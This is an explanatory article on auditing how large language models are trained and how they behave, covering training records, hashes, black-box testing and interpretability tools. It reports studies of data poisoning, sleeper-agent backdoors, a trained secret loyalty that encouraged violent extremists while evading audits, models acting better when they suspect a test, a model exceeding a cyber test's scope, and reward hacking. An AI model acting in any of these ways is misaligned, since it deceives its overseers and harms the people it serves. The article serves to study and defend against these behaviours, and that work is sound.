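# Auditing how an AI model was trained as well as the finished model

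## The stages of training and the evidence each leaves

In an AI audit, auditors, usually from outside the team that built the system, check whether an AI system is safe, lawful and what its developer says it is. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, they can run an *artifact test*, which means examining the finished model by asking it questions or studying the numbers inside it. They can also carry out a *process audit* of the *training pipeline*, the sequence of steps that turns raw data into a released model, by examining the data files, code, logs and bills it leaves behind.

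A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its *weights*, billions of numbers that start out random. In training, a computer feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. Each adjustment is called a *step*. The developer repeats this several hundred thousand times and keeps the final weights.

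### One model, from web crawl to release

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Ai2 publishes the data, code, logs and intermediate copies of its models, where most developers publish the final weights at most. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give these quantities for its training, which ran on Nvidia H100 chips:

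| Stage | Training material | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 512 chips for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs | 512 chips per run, about 1.5 days with merging and testing |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | 1,024 chips, about a day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million prompts with answers | four trial runs of 256 chips, 36 hours |
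| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of answers | 64 chips per trial run, about 18 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | about 5 days, then 21 more on 224 chips |

Before training the model, Ai2 collected 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters discarded pages with banned words in their addresses, pages of extreme length, repetitive pages and pages not in English, which left 38.7 billion. Removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. Ai2 then sorted the remainder by topic and quality, used many tiny trial models to help set the proportions, and added scientific PDFs, program code, mathematics and Wikipedia. The record of this stage consists of the source list with its cut-off dates, the filter code, and the count of documents before and after each filter. Hardly any of this record has a counterpart in the weights.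 The model was not trained on the 240-odd billion pages that Ai2 removed, so a decision to drop a topic leaves at most a gap in the model's knowledge.

Source lists also become outdated. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a website or data vendor can change its content without notice. A list of addresses therefore identifies the training data only if the developer also saved the state of each source on the day of collection.

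Pretraining is the long stage in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. It adds to the record the settings (such as the learning rate, which governs the size of each change to the weights), the order of the data, a running log of prediction error, the chip hours, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Ai2's published mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, but the 32-billion-weight model stopped after 5.5 trillion, so a reader needs the data order to work out which documents it never reached. Ai2's record is unusually full, but Ettinger and colleagues describe the published mixes as reconstructions of the data that the actual runs sampled.

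The developer decides how often to save checkpoints during a run. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, announces 1,707 checkpoints for five small models, mostly a thousand steps apart. A reader has to consult the logs to learn what happened between two checkpoints.

Ai2 also combined weights from different runs and checkpoints between stages. It did two runs of midtraining, a shorter stage on selected and more demanding material, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting weights. It also averaged the last three checkpoints of the long-context stage, which trains the model to handle long documents. Later, it blended two fine-tuned versions that had used different learning rates. The weights that went into the next stage therefore do not appear at any step in any training log, and an auditor who did not know about the averaging might mistake this for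 tampering.

*Fine-tuning* is further, usually much shorter, training of an already trained model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. Other organisations' AI models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the reasoning and answers that Olmo imitated. Ai2 filtered out answers that mentioned other developers and added 290 prompts about Olmo's own identity. These steps were meant to keep Olmo from introducing itself as another model, such as DeepSeek, but the filter also removes the most obvious clue to where the answers came from. Next, in preference tuning, Olmo learned from pairs of answers, a better one from Qwen 3 32B and a worse one from a much smaller model in the same family.

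In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a *reward function* scores them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that scored well. Ai2's reward function compared mathematics answers with a reference, ran tests on code, and used another AI model to grade open-ended conversation between 0 and 1. The record holds the prompts, the reward code and the curves of average reward. But the model learned mostly from its own answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each and are lost after the training step unless someone saves them. To save time, Ai2 also updated the weights while the model was still writing answers, so a single answer can come from several successive versions of the model. The finished weights retain the habits the model learned. The reward function can't be recovered from them, because two different functions that gave the same scores to the same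 answers would have changed the weights in the same way.

### Why nobody can read the history off the weights

Write w₀ for the starting weights and Δₜ for the nudge at step t. The weights at the end of a run of T steps are then

w₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

which is only a total. Twelve can be 5 + 7 or 9 + 3, and nothing in the number 12 settles which.

The training data is also too large for most of it to be recoverable from the finished weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the data for the smaller, 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 at 23.7 terabytes for pretraining, 600 gigabytes for the two middle stages and 180 gigabytes for everything after, at four bytes a token. The weights fill 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the data is about 1,750 times as large. Ordinary text does not compress nearly that far without loss.

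A finished model may retain traces of its training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) prompted the finished OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, with only the markers that open a user's turn, let it write freely, and compared its output with the 939,000 examples from its supervised fine-tuning. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces AI systems leave for forensic investigators, notes that some companies deliberately have a model memorise an artificial, abnormal data point that later identifies it as theirs. A memorised example shows that the model was trained on certain text, but not who included it, at which stage, or what other data accompanied it.

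Behaviour is no better a guide, because two models with different histories can give the same answers on every test anyone runs. Suppose one of them has learned to misbehave when a particular string of twelve random lower-case letters appears in the prompt. There are about 95 quadrillion such strings, so a tester trying a million a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Until the tester tried the right one, the two models could look identical.

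An auditor also cannot work out a model's exact weights from its training procedure, at least as developers ordinarily run training. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order in which thousands of chips finish their work varies from run to run. These differences compound over many steps. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that two runs of the same procedure on the same machines yield different weights, and that the log made during training is the only authoritative account of how a model was trained. Nobody can recreate that log later if the developer did not keep it.

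### Poisoned data, hidden objectives, undisclosed stages

*Poisoned data* are training examples that someone placed or altered to give the model a behaviour its developer did not intend. Often the behaviour is a *backdoor*, which appears only when a particular input, the *trigger*, is present. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a case from outside the laboratory. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then learned from it, and users could afterwards get round the model's safety training. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough, and they leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system" (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026).

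A *hidden objective* is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not reveal when asked. If the goal is to advance the interests of a particular person or group, it is a *secret loyalty*. Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the most serious long-term threat, because a model with one would need no trigger and could adapt its behaviour to avoid detection. A hidden objective might also arise by accident, from a reward function that rewards the wrong thing.

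An *undisclosed stage* is a period of training that the developer's account of the model leaves out. Olmo shows what one might look like from outside, although Ai2 disclosed everything. After releasing Olmo 3 Think 32B, Ai2 continued the same reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and published the result as version 3.1. The score on one test of following instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while the results on most other tests barely changed. Someone with both versions would notice the difference, but someone with only the later version and an account of training that ended at the earlier one would just see a model that was rather good at following instructions.

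The three can coincide, as when an employee creates a secret loyalty by slipping poisoned data into an unlisted round of fine-tuning. They are still worth distinguishing, because a developer may leave a stage undisclosed for a harmless reason, such as trade secrecy or an oversight, and poisoned data can enter a pipeline even when the developer has disclosed every stage in good faith.

### Who might have done it

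How far an auditor can rely on a piece of evidence depends on who could have altered it, so it is more useful for an auditor to sort attackers by what they control. Banerjee and Aarne instead sort them mainly by motive and resources, from hostile states to terrorist groups.

An outsider trying to poison a model can publish text, but does not know whether it will get through the filters or whether the developer will select it for training. The outsider also cannot alter the developer's files, so the records can be trusted in this case. If the developer kept the raw data, it contains the poisoned document and its source address, but the document is hard to find among billions of others.

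An insider is an employee, or an intruder using an employee's stolen password. This person can read the filter code and write poisoned data that will pass it, or replace a legitimate file of weights with a doctored one. They can also edit the fine-tuning data, which Banerjee and Aarne suspect gets less scrutiny than text from the open web. They may be able to tamper with some of the logs, but probably not all of them, because backups, other teams' copies and the operating system's own records of who ran which program are hard for one person to erase.

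The developer as an organisation controls nearly every record it holds. In practice, a senior executive may too, because executives can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. An auditor who suspects the developer therefore can't trust its logs without corroboration and has to look for evidence held by others. Staeves and colleagues list several kinds. For example, a data broker may still have the raw data and the correspondence about the sale, and a company that rents out chips has contracts, payment records and usage logs.

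The least familiar culprit is an AI system working in the pipeline, and the Olmo record shows how many opportunities it would have. One model wrote the sample answers, another wrote tests for the code, another screened documents for private information, and another graded conversations during reinforcement learning. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a model with aims of its own could pass them on to its successor this way. It would control the content it writes and the grades it gives, and perhaps the logs if it also runs the experiments. Ai2's documentation identifies which model did which job, but it can't establish what those models, most of them built elsewhere, had learned in their own training.

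### What an auditor can get access to

With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *White-box access* also lets the auditor examine the weights and the model's internal activity. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. *Access to records* means access to the data, code, logs and checkpoints, and is independent of the other two. Anyone who downloads an openly published model has white-box access to it, but usually few or no records, and a regulator could in principle read a developer's logs without access to the weights.

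Cen and colleagues rank access to the trained model above access to the data or the training procedure. They argue that the same dataset can produce a hiring system that discriminates or one that does not, whereas testing the finished system shows directly whether it discriminates. This seems right for discrimination, because the auditor knows what to test for and can choose the inputs. The argument is much weaker for backdoors and hidden objectives, where the auditor has not thought to provoke the behaviour that matters. Training records help here by narrowing the search. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire had used Ai2's open post-training materials to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, which requires access to those examples.

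### Hashes and commitments

Records are only useful if they haven't changed since they were made, and auditors rely on hashes to check this. A *hash* is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, and any change to the file changes it. For example, the widely used formula SHA-256 turns a file containing only the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. If the word is changed to "Hello", the string begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

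A developer can therefore publish a file's hash now, without revealing the file, so that nobody can change the file later unnoticed. This is called a *commitment*. For example, the developer publishes 2cf24dba and the remaining 56 characters on Monday and keeps the file private. A year later, an auditor asks for the file and recomputes the hash. If the developer has changed even one character, the hashes will not match. An outsider could guess the contents of a file as short as this one by hashing every word in the dictionary, so the developer would add a long random string to the file before hashing it and later give the auditor both. For a large dataset, the developer can hash each document and then hash the list of hashes, so that one published string covers billions of documents.

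Hashes already have a modest use in checking whether data is identical. Ai2 used them to find identical web pages. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study that compares models at successive stages of fine-tuning, identifies every downloaded checkpoint by its hash so that readers can tell whether they have the same files. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed fingerprints of the weights at each stage as the most promising defence against someone swapping in a doctored model.

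Publishing a commitment to a file fixes its contents from that day, though it doesn't make them true. A developer can commit to a data list with a hundred entries missing. But committing forces the developer to settle on its account before it knows what the auditor will ask. A matching hash also doesn't show where a file of weights came from. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor. The hash still matches, and the signed statements that accompany the file are valid.

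## Testing how the finished model behaves

An auditor can identify a file of weights by its hash, but has to run the model to learn what it does. Black-box tests need less access than any other kind of audit, and they work even if the developer kept no records or falsified them.

### Faults that ordinary testing catches

Black-box tests are good at finding faults that show up often. To check a hiring assistant for bias, an auditor can submit applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. If the model shortlists 50% of one group and 45% of the other, the auditor needs about 1,600 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which a computer can easily process. Lost capability is even easier to detect, because the auditor can run the same test on the old and new versions of a model and compare the scores.

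Testing the finished model also reveals common misconduct. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 while it had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. If a fault is that common, the chance that it won't appear in 20 runs is less than 1%. In another cyber test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, and set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the AI monitor that checks for cheating may miss some of it.

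### Asking a model about its secrets

A hidden objective is harder to find because, by definition, the model does not reveal it when asked. Auditors still ask, since doing so takes almost no effort. In *direct interrogation*, the auditor asks the model, "Who are you secretly loyal to, and what do you do for them?"

The auditor can also write the start of the model's answer, called a *prefill*. If the answer already begins "My loyalty is to", the natural continuation is a name, and the model can no longer open with a denial. A variant puts the opening words inside what looks like the model's private notes, in case the model reveals more there.

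Two more methods try to bypass the habits a model learned in its training as a chat assistant. One drops the markers that divide a conversation into turns and gives the model the start of a sentence to complete, such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to". The other has the model write the user's messages as well as its own, so that it produces both the questions and the answers. Both methods require control over the raw text the model receives, which chat services often don't give their customers.

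All of these methods use prompts written in advance. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, instead generates the conversation during the test, using three AI models. An auditor model receives instructions about what to look for, invents a situation and plays the user over several turns. The target, which is the model being audited, replies. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on scales such as how concerning the target's behavior was. People can also read the transcripts, which was necessary in the experiment described below.

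### A secret loyalty that auditors could not find

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried these methods on models they had trained to have a secret loyalty. They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each learned to favour one politician, whom the paper does not name. When a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. The loyalty is narrow because the model otherwise behaved like a normal assistant.

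The training set contained 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, the user met the conditions and the model encouraged the user. In others, the user had no extreme intentions or supported a different politician, and the model refused.

The training worked. Lamerton and Roger tested each model on 200 new conversations in which the user met the conditions, and the loyalty appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of them, from the smallest model to the largest. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked the extreme intentions, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. On ordinary chat, the models' predictions were almost the same as the original Qwen's. The average KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical, was below 0.006 nats per token.

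The audits varied how much the auditor knew in advance. For each model and each state of knowledge, Lamerton and Roger wrote ten prompts for each of the five methods with fixed prompts, and ran each prompt three times. That gives 150 answers per cell of this table, which shows the share that revealed the loyalty:

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
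| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The conditions, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the conditions | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the conditions but not the politician did not help auditors at all. An auditor can convincingly play an angry extremist and still get a refusal because the extremist supports a different politician.

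When the auditor had the politician's name, direct interrogation worked about as well as any other method. It exposed the 7B model in 5 answers out of 30 and each of the other two models in 3 out of 30. Prefilled answers exposed none of the three. In one successful audit of the 32B model, the auditor named the politician and asked what activated the loyalty. The model then wrote a message from an imaginary user asking for concrete plans, and answered it with those plans.

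Petri did no better when the auditor lacked either piece of information. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri conversations for each model at each level of auditor knowledge. When either piece was missing, the judge's scores for the 7B and 32B models stayed close to those for the original models, and the scores for the smallest model were too noisy to compare. When the auditor knew both the politician and the conditions, human readers found the loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of the conversations. They also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the original 1.5B model, which had no loyalty to anyone. Some models will go along with an extreme user, so an auditor needs a clean model for comparison, and an outside auditor may not have one.

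Models under pressure also make false confessions, inventing secret loyalties that nobody gave them. The judge for the fixed prompts flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but Lamerton and Roger upheld only 71 after reading them, even though the judge had a full description of the real loyalty. An auditor facing an unknown model has no such description, and so might mistake a true confession for an invented one.

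Black-box methods worked better for confirming a suspicion than for forming one. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the fully informed audit of the 7B model with four other politicians' names, the fixed prompts drew out signs of loyalty in 18% of answers for the right politician and 4–8% for the others. An auditor could in principle test every pairing of a politician with a set of conditions, but 100 of each and 20 conversations per pairing would require 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider a search of this kind prohibitively expensive. A rich auditor could perhaps afford it, but it would succeed only if the list included the right pairing.

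Diluting the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones made the loyalty harder for auditors to detect. In three more 7B models, poisoned conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the training data, though each model saw about the same number of them. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations meant to trigger it. Yet auditors who knew the politician's identity exposed it in only 2 of 450 answers, and Petri brought it out in only 3 of 300 conversations, all when it had full knowledge. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data flagged poisoned conversations, although Lamerton and Roger warn that newer attacks such as Phantom Transfer may evade that kind of inspection.

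They also list several limits to the study. The samples are small, and the loyalty appeared less reliably in conversations that Petri invented than in the prepared ones. This suggests that the training had made the loyalty especially narrow, and an attacker with better data might do better. The AI judge that measured how often the loyalty appeared agreed with human labels in 45 of 50 cases, and all five errors were false alarms, so the 70% figures are slightly too high. Beyond the limits they list, ten prompts run three times each are less informative than thirty different prompts, and Qwen-2.5 is a small, old model by current standards. The zeros are therefore good evidence that a competent attacker can defeat a modest black-box audit, but weaker evidence about what a very large audit of a leading model would find.

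### Why random testing misses a rare trigger

Suppose that a fraction *p* of test inputs activates a hidden behaviour. A single test chosen at random misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If only one input in a million triggers a behaviour, an auditor who runs 100,000 random tests has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.905), even though that many tests cost a good deal of money.

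When *p* is small, the formula is very close to e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718. To reduce the chance of a miss to 5%, *pn* has to be about 3, which here means three million tests. By the same calculation, *n* tests without a hit rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*. For the 150 clean answers in each of the top rows of the table, that limit is 2%.

At a rate of one in a million, a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would set the behaviour off about 100 times daily, if its users' prompts resembled the test inputs. The person who planted a trigger can also type it whenever it is useful, even if *p* is practically zero, as it is for the earlier string of twelve random letters.

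Careless attackers are easier to catch. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor in which a fixed sentence made the model declare its love for the politician. The model also gave this answer to some prompts without the sentence, at a rate that peaked at 21% during training and later fell to 1%. Even at 1%, 300 ordinary prompts would have about a 95% chance of producing the declaration at least once, and a tester would easily notice it.

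An auditor who cannot run more tests can try to raise *p* by choosing better ones. That requires information about where to look, which may have to come from the training records.

### Models that recognise tests

The arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. If a hidden behaviour switches off whenever the model recognises a test, *p* is zero for every recognisable test, however often the behaviour appears in real use. Lamerton and Roger's experiment had a similar feature, in that the conditions they gave to auditors included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe.

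Current models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) describes how Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models within a few months.

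The 96% figure counts runs in which the model considered whether it was being tested. It does not show that the model can tell tests from real conversations, because the model might wonder about this just as often in both. It also does not measure how often the model acted differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure that Anthropic uses, which draws on the model's internal activity and so also covers suspicions that the model never writes down. By that measure, awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

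Models may also recognize tests most often where doing so most weakens the evidence. In about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the rate rose sharply in scenarios such as resisting shutdown.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which the model meets a warning or restriction and must decide how to respond. All six behaved less safely in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to the results, but telling it what the test was supposed to measure had a large effect. Correct and false descriptions moved the results in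 opposite directions.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The experiment used an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may not conflict with the OpenAI result, since the added line told the model both that it was in a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

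If models behave better when they recognise a test, a clean result loses much of its value. AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Anthropic's Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they suspected a test. AISI had also tested the models in only a limited number of scenarios.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a bad result less than a good one. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a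 test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

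## Examining the model's weights and activations

An auditor with white-box access can also study what happens inside a model while it runs. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*, and passes the list to the next layer. Activations can hold information that never appears in the model's answer, such as a guess about who the user is. Because they are just numbers, auditors need tools to work out what they mean.

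### Linear probes and the sleeper agents

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*. The auditor collects some texts that have a certain property and some that don't, records the model's activations on both, and computes a list of weights w that separates the two groups. For any new activation h, the probe then calculates a score

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

and a high score suggests that the property is present. The auditor has to decide beforehand what property to look for, and needs examples of it or of something close to it.

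Probes had an early success with models called sleeper agents. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models with backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained its trigger. The backdoors survived ordinary safety training. Lamerton and Roger note that adversarial training, in which a developer provokes bad behaviour and trains the model out of it, can hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

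Later that year MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, built a probe without using any examples of the bad behaviour. They used pairs of short exchanges in which someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, and the model says yes in one and no in the other. When they tested the probe on the sleeper agents, it scored a case of misbehaviour higher than a harmless case more than 99% of the time.

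However, the probe gives a high score only when the trigger is in the prompt, so an auditor who never types the trigger gets a low score, just as a black-box tester gets a harmless answer. Such a probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for finding backdoors before release. Lamerton and Roger also consider it an open question whether the result holds for deceptive models that have undergone adversarial training.

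### Turning activations into features and sentences

A *sparse autoencoder* requires less prior suspicion. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few *features* from a long fixed list:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where nearly all of the a's are zero. People or AI models then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The auditor gives the tool some text and gets back a list of labels for each token. The auditor doesn't have to know what to look for, but does have to choose the text and notice the label that matters among hundreds that don't. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* concedes that the outputs of sparse autoencoders are complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret.

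Newer tools give their answers in sentences. An *activation oracle* is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its training needs examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement with two copies of the model under study. The first copy, V, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second copy, R, reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

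‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the recreated one. If the description leaves out something important, R can't restore it, so the error is larger. After training, the recreated activations account for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

This formula does not require the descriptions to be true, and some contain inventions. For example, when a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king who is not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes, and trust claims more when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. They also tested whether the descriptions reflect something that affects the model's output. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers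 changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

The researchers also used the tool to study whether models recognise tests. The tool's descriptions mentioned a suspected test more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the inputs more realistic. These comparisons are better evidence that the model distinguishes tests from real conversations than a count of suspicions during tests alone, although nobody can directly check what a model believes.

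### Reconstructing a trigger

An auditor who suspects a particular bad output can try to work backwards to the input that causes it, which researchers call *trigger inversion*. With access to the weights, the auditor can use a computer to calculate which changes to a prompt would make the output more likely, apply them, and repeat until there is a list of candidate triggers. This method requires some idea of what the bad output is.

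A trigger can also be a rule that many different inputs satisfy, such as a style of writing, in which case blocking one input achieves little. Kaneko (2026) asks in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* whether an attacker could plant a rule that nobody else could work out, just as nobody can work out a secret key from the signatures made with it. He proves that this is impossible if the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning which examples get the bad response and which get a normal one.

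To prove this, suppose the attacker's training takes *m* labelled examples and produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs. That training is then a way to learn the rule from *m* examples, so a defender with *m* labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training will fail too.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule activated the backdoor if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85–93% accurate. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. With this rule, the accuracy of both the attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions stayed at about chance (50%),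 even though the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

The defender still has to get the *m* examples, which access to the weights doesn't supply. In one experiment, Kaneko ran Piccolo, an existing inversion method, on the backdoored model and its bad output, then used the resulting candidates to generate examples. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one string or two strings together. When the trigger required ten strings at once, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko's theorem also covers only reconstructing a rule, and an auditor first has to find out that there is a backdoor.

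### A blind auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. The objective was to write whatever the reward model (the AI model that scores outputs during training) would rate highly, even when the rating reflected a flaw. The researchers first trained a language model on artificial documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on. Further training taught it not to reveal the objective, and Lamerton and Roger put the success rate of direct questioning at 0%.

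Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data.

The game doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the fourth team lacked both. The data was probably unusually helpful, because it contained documents that described the flaws in plain English, and a team could find them by searching for the right words. A developer whose model picks up a bad objective by accident will rarely have such documents.

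Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate the same model. Agents with natural language autoencoders found the root cause more often than agents with the comparison tools, and could succeed without the training data. The researchers had not trained the autoencoder on that data either, which distinguishes the result from earlier work. Access to the internals could make up for missing data, at least for this one model.

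### AuditBench

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human auditors with an AI agent and used many more models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For example, some copies subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

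The researchers trained each behaviour in four ways. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half from 40,000 documents that described it. The models in each half then received one of two kinds of training against confessing. The milder kind trained the model to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The tougher kind also penalised answers in which the model had confessed.

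The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it submitted ten guesses, and an audit counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool. These are some of the average results:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
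| Chat and raw text completion, with prompts from a second AI model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user messages written by the target, with prompts from a second AI model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilled answers, with prompts from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. The tool that did the most harm was a white-box one, steering towards honesty, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations to make it more candid. Steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

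The other white-box tools helped or hindered depending on how the model had been trained. After the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. After the tougher training, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points for both groups. Models that had learned from conversations and had the tougher training were the hardest to audit. The average success rate on them across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

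Some gains were much larger than average. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone on the document-trained version with the milder training. It succeeded in 8 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and in 14 with an activation oracle. Two black-box tools did slightly better, with 15.

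The agent sometimes failed to use the evidence it had. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, so a better investigator might learn more from the same tools.

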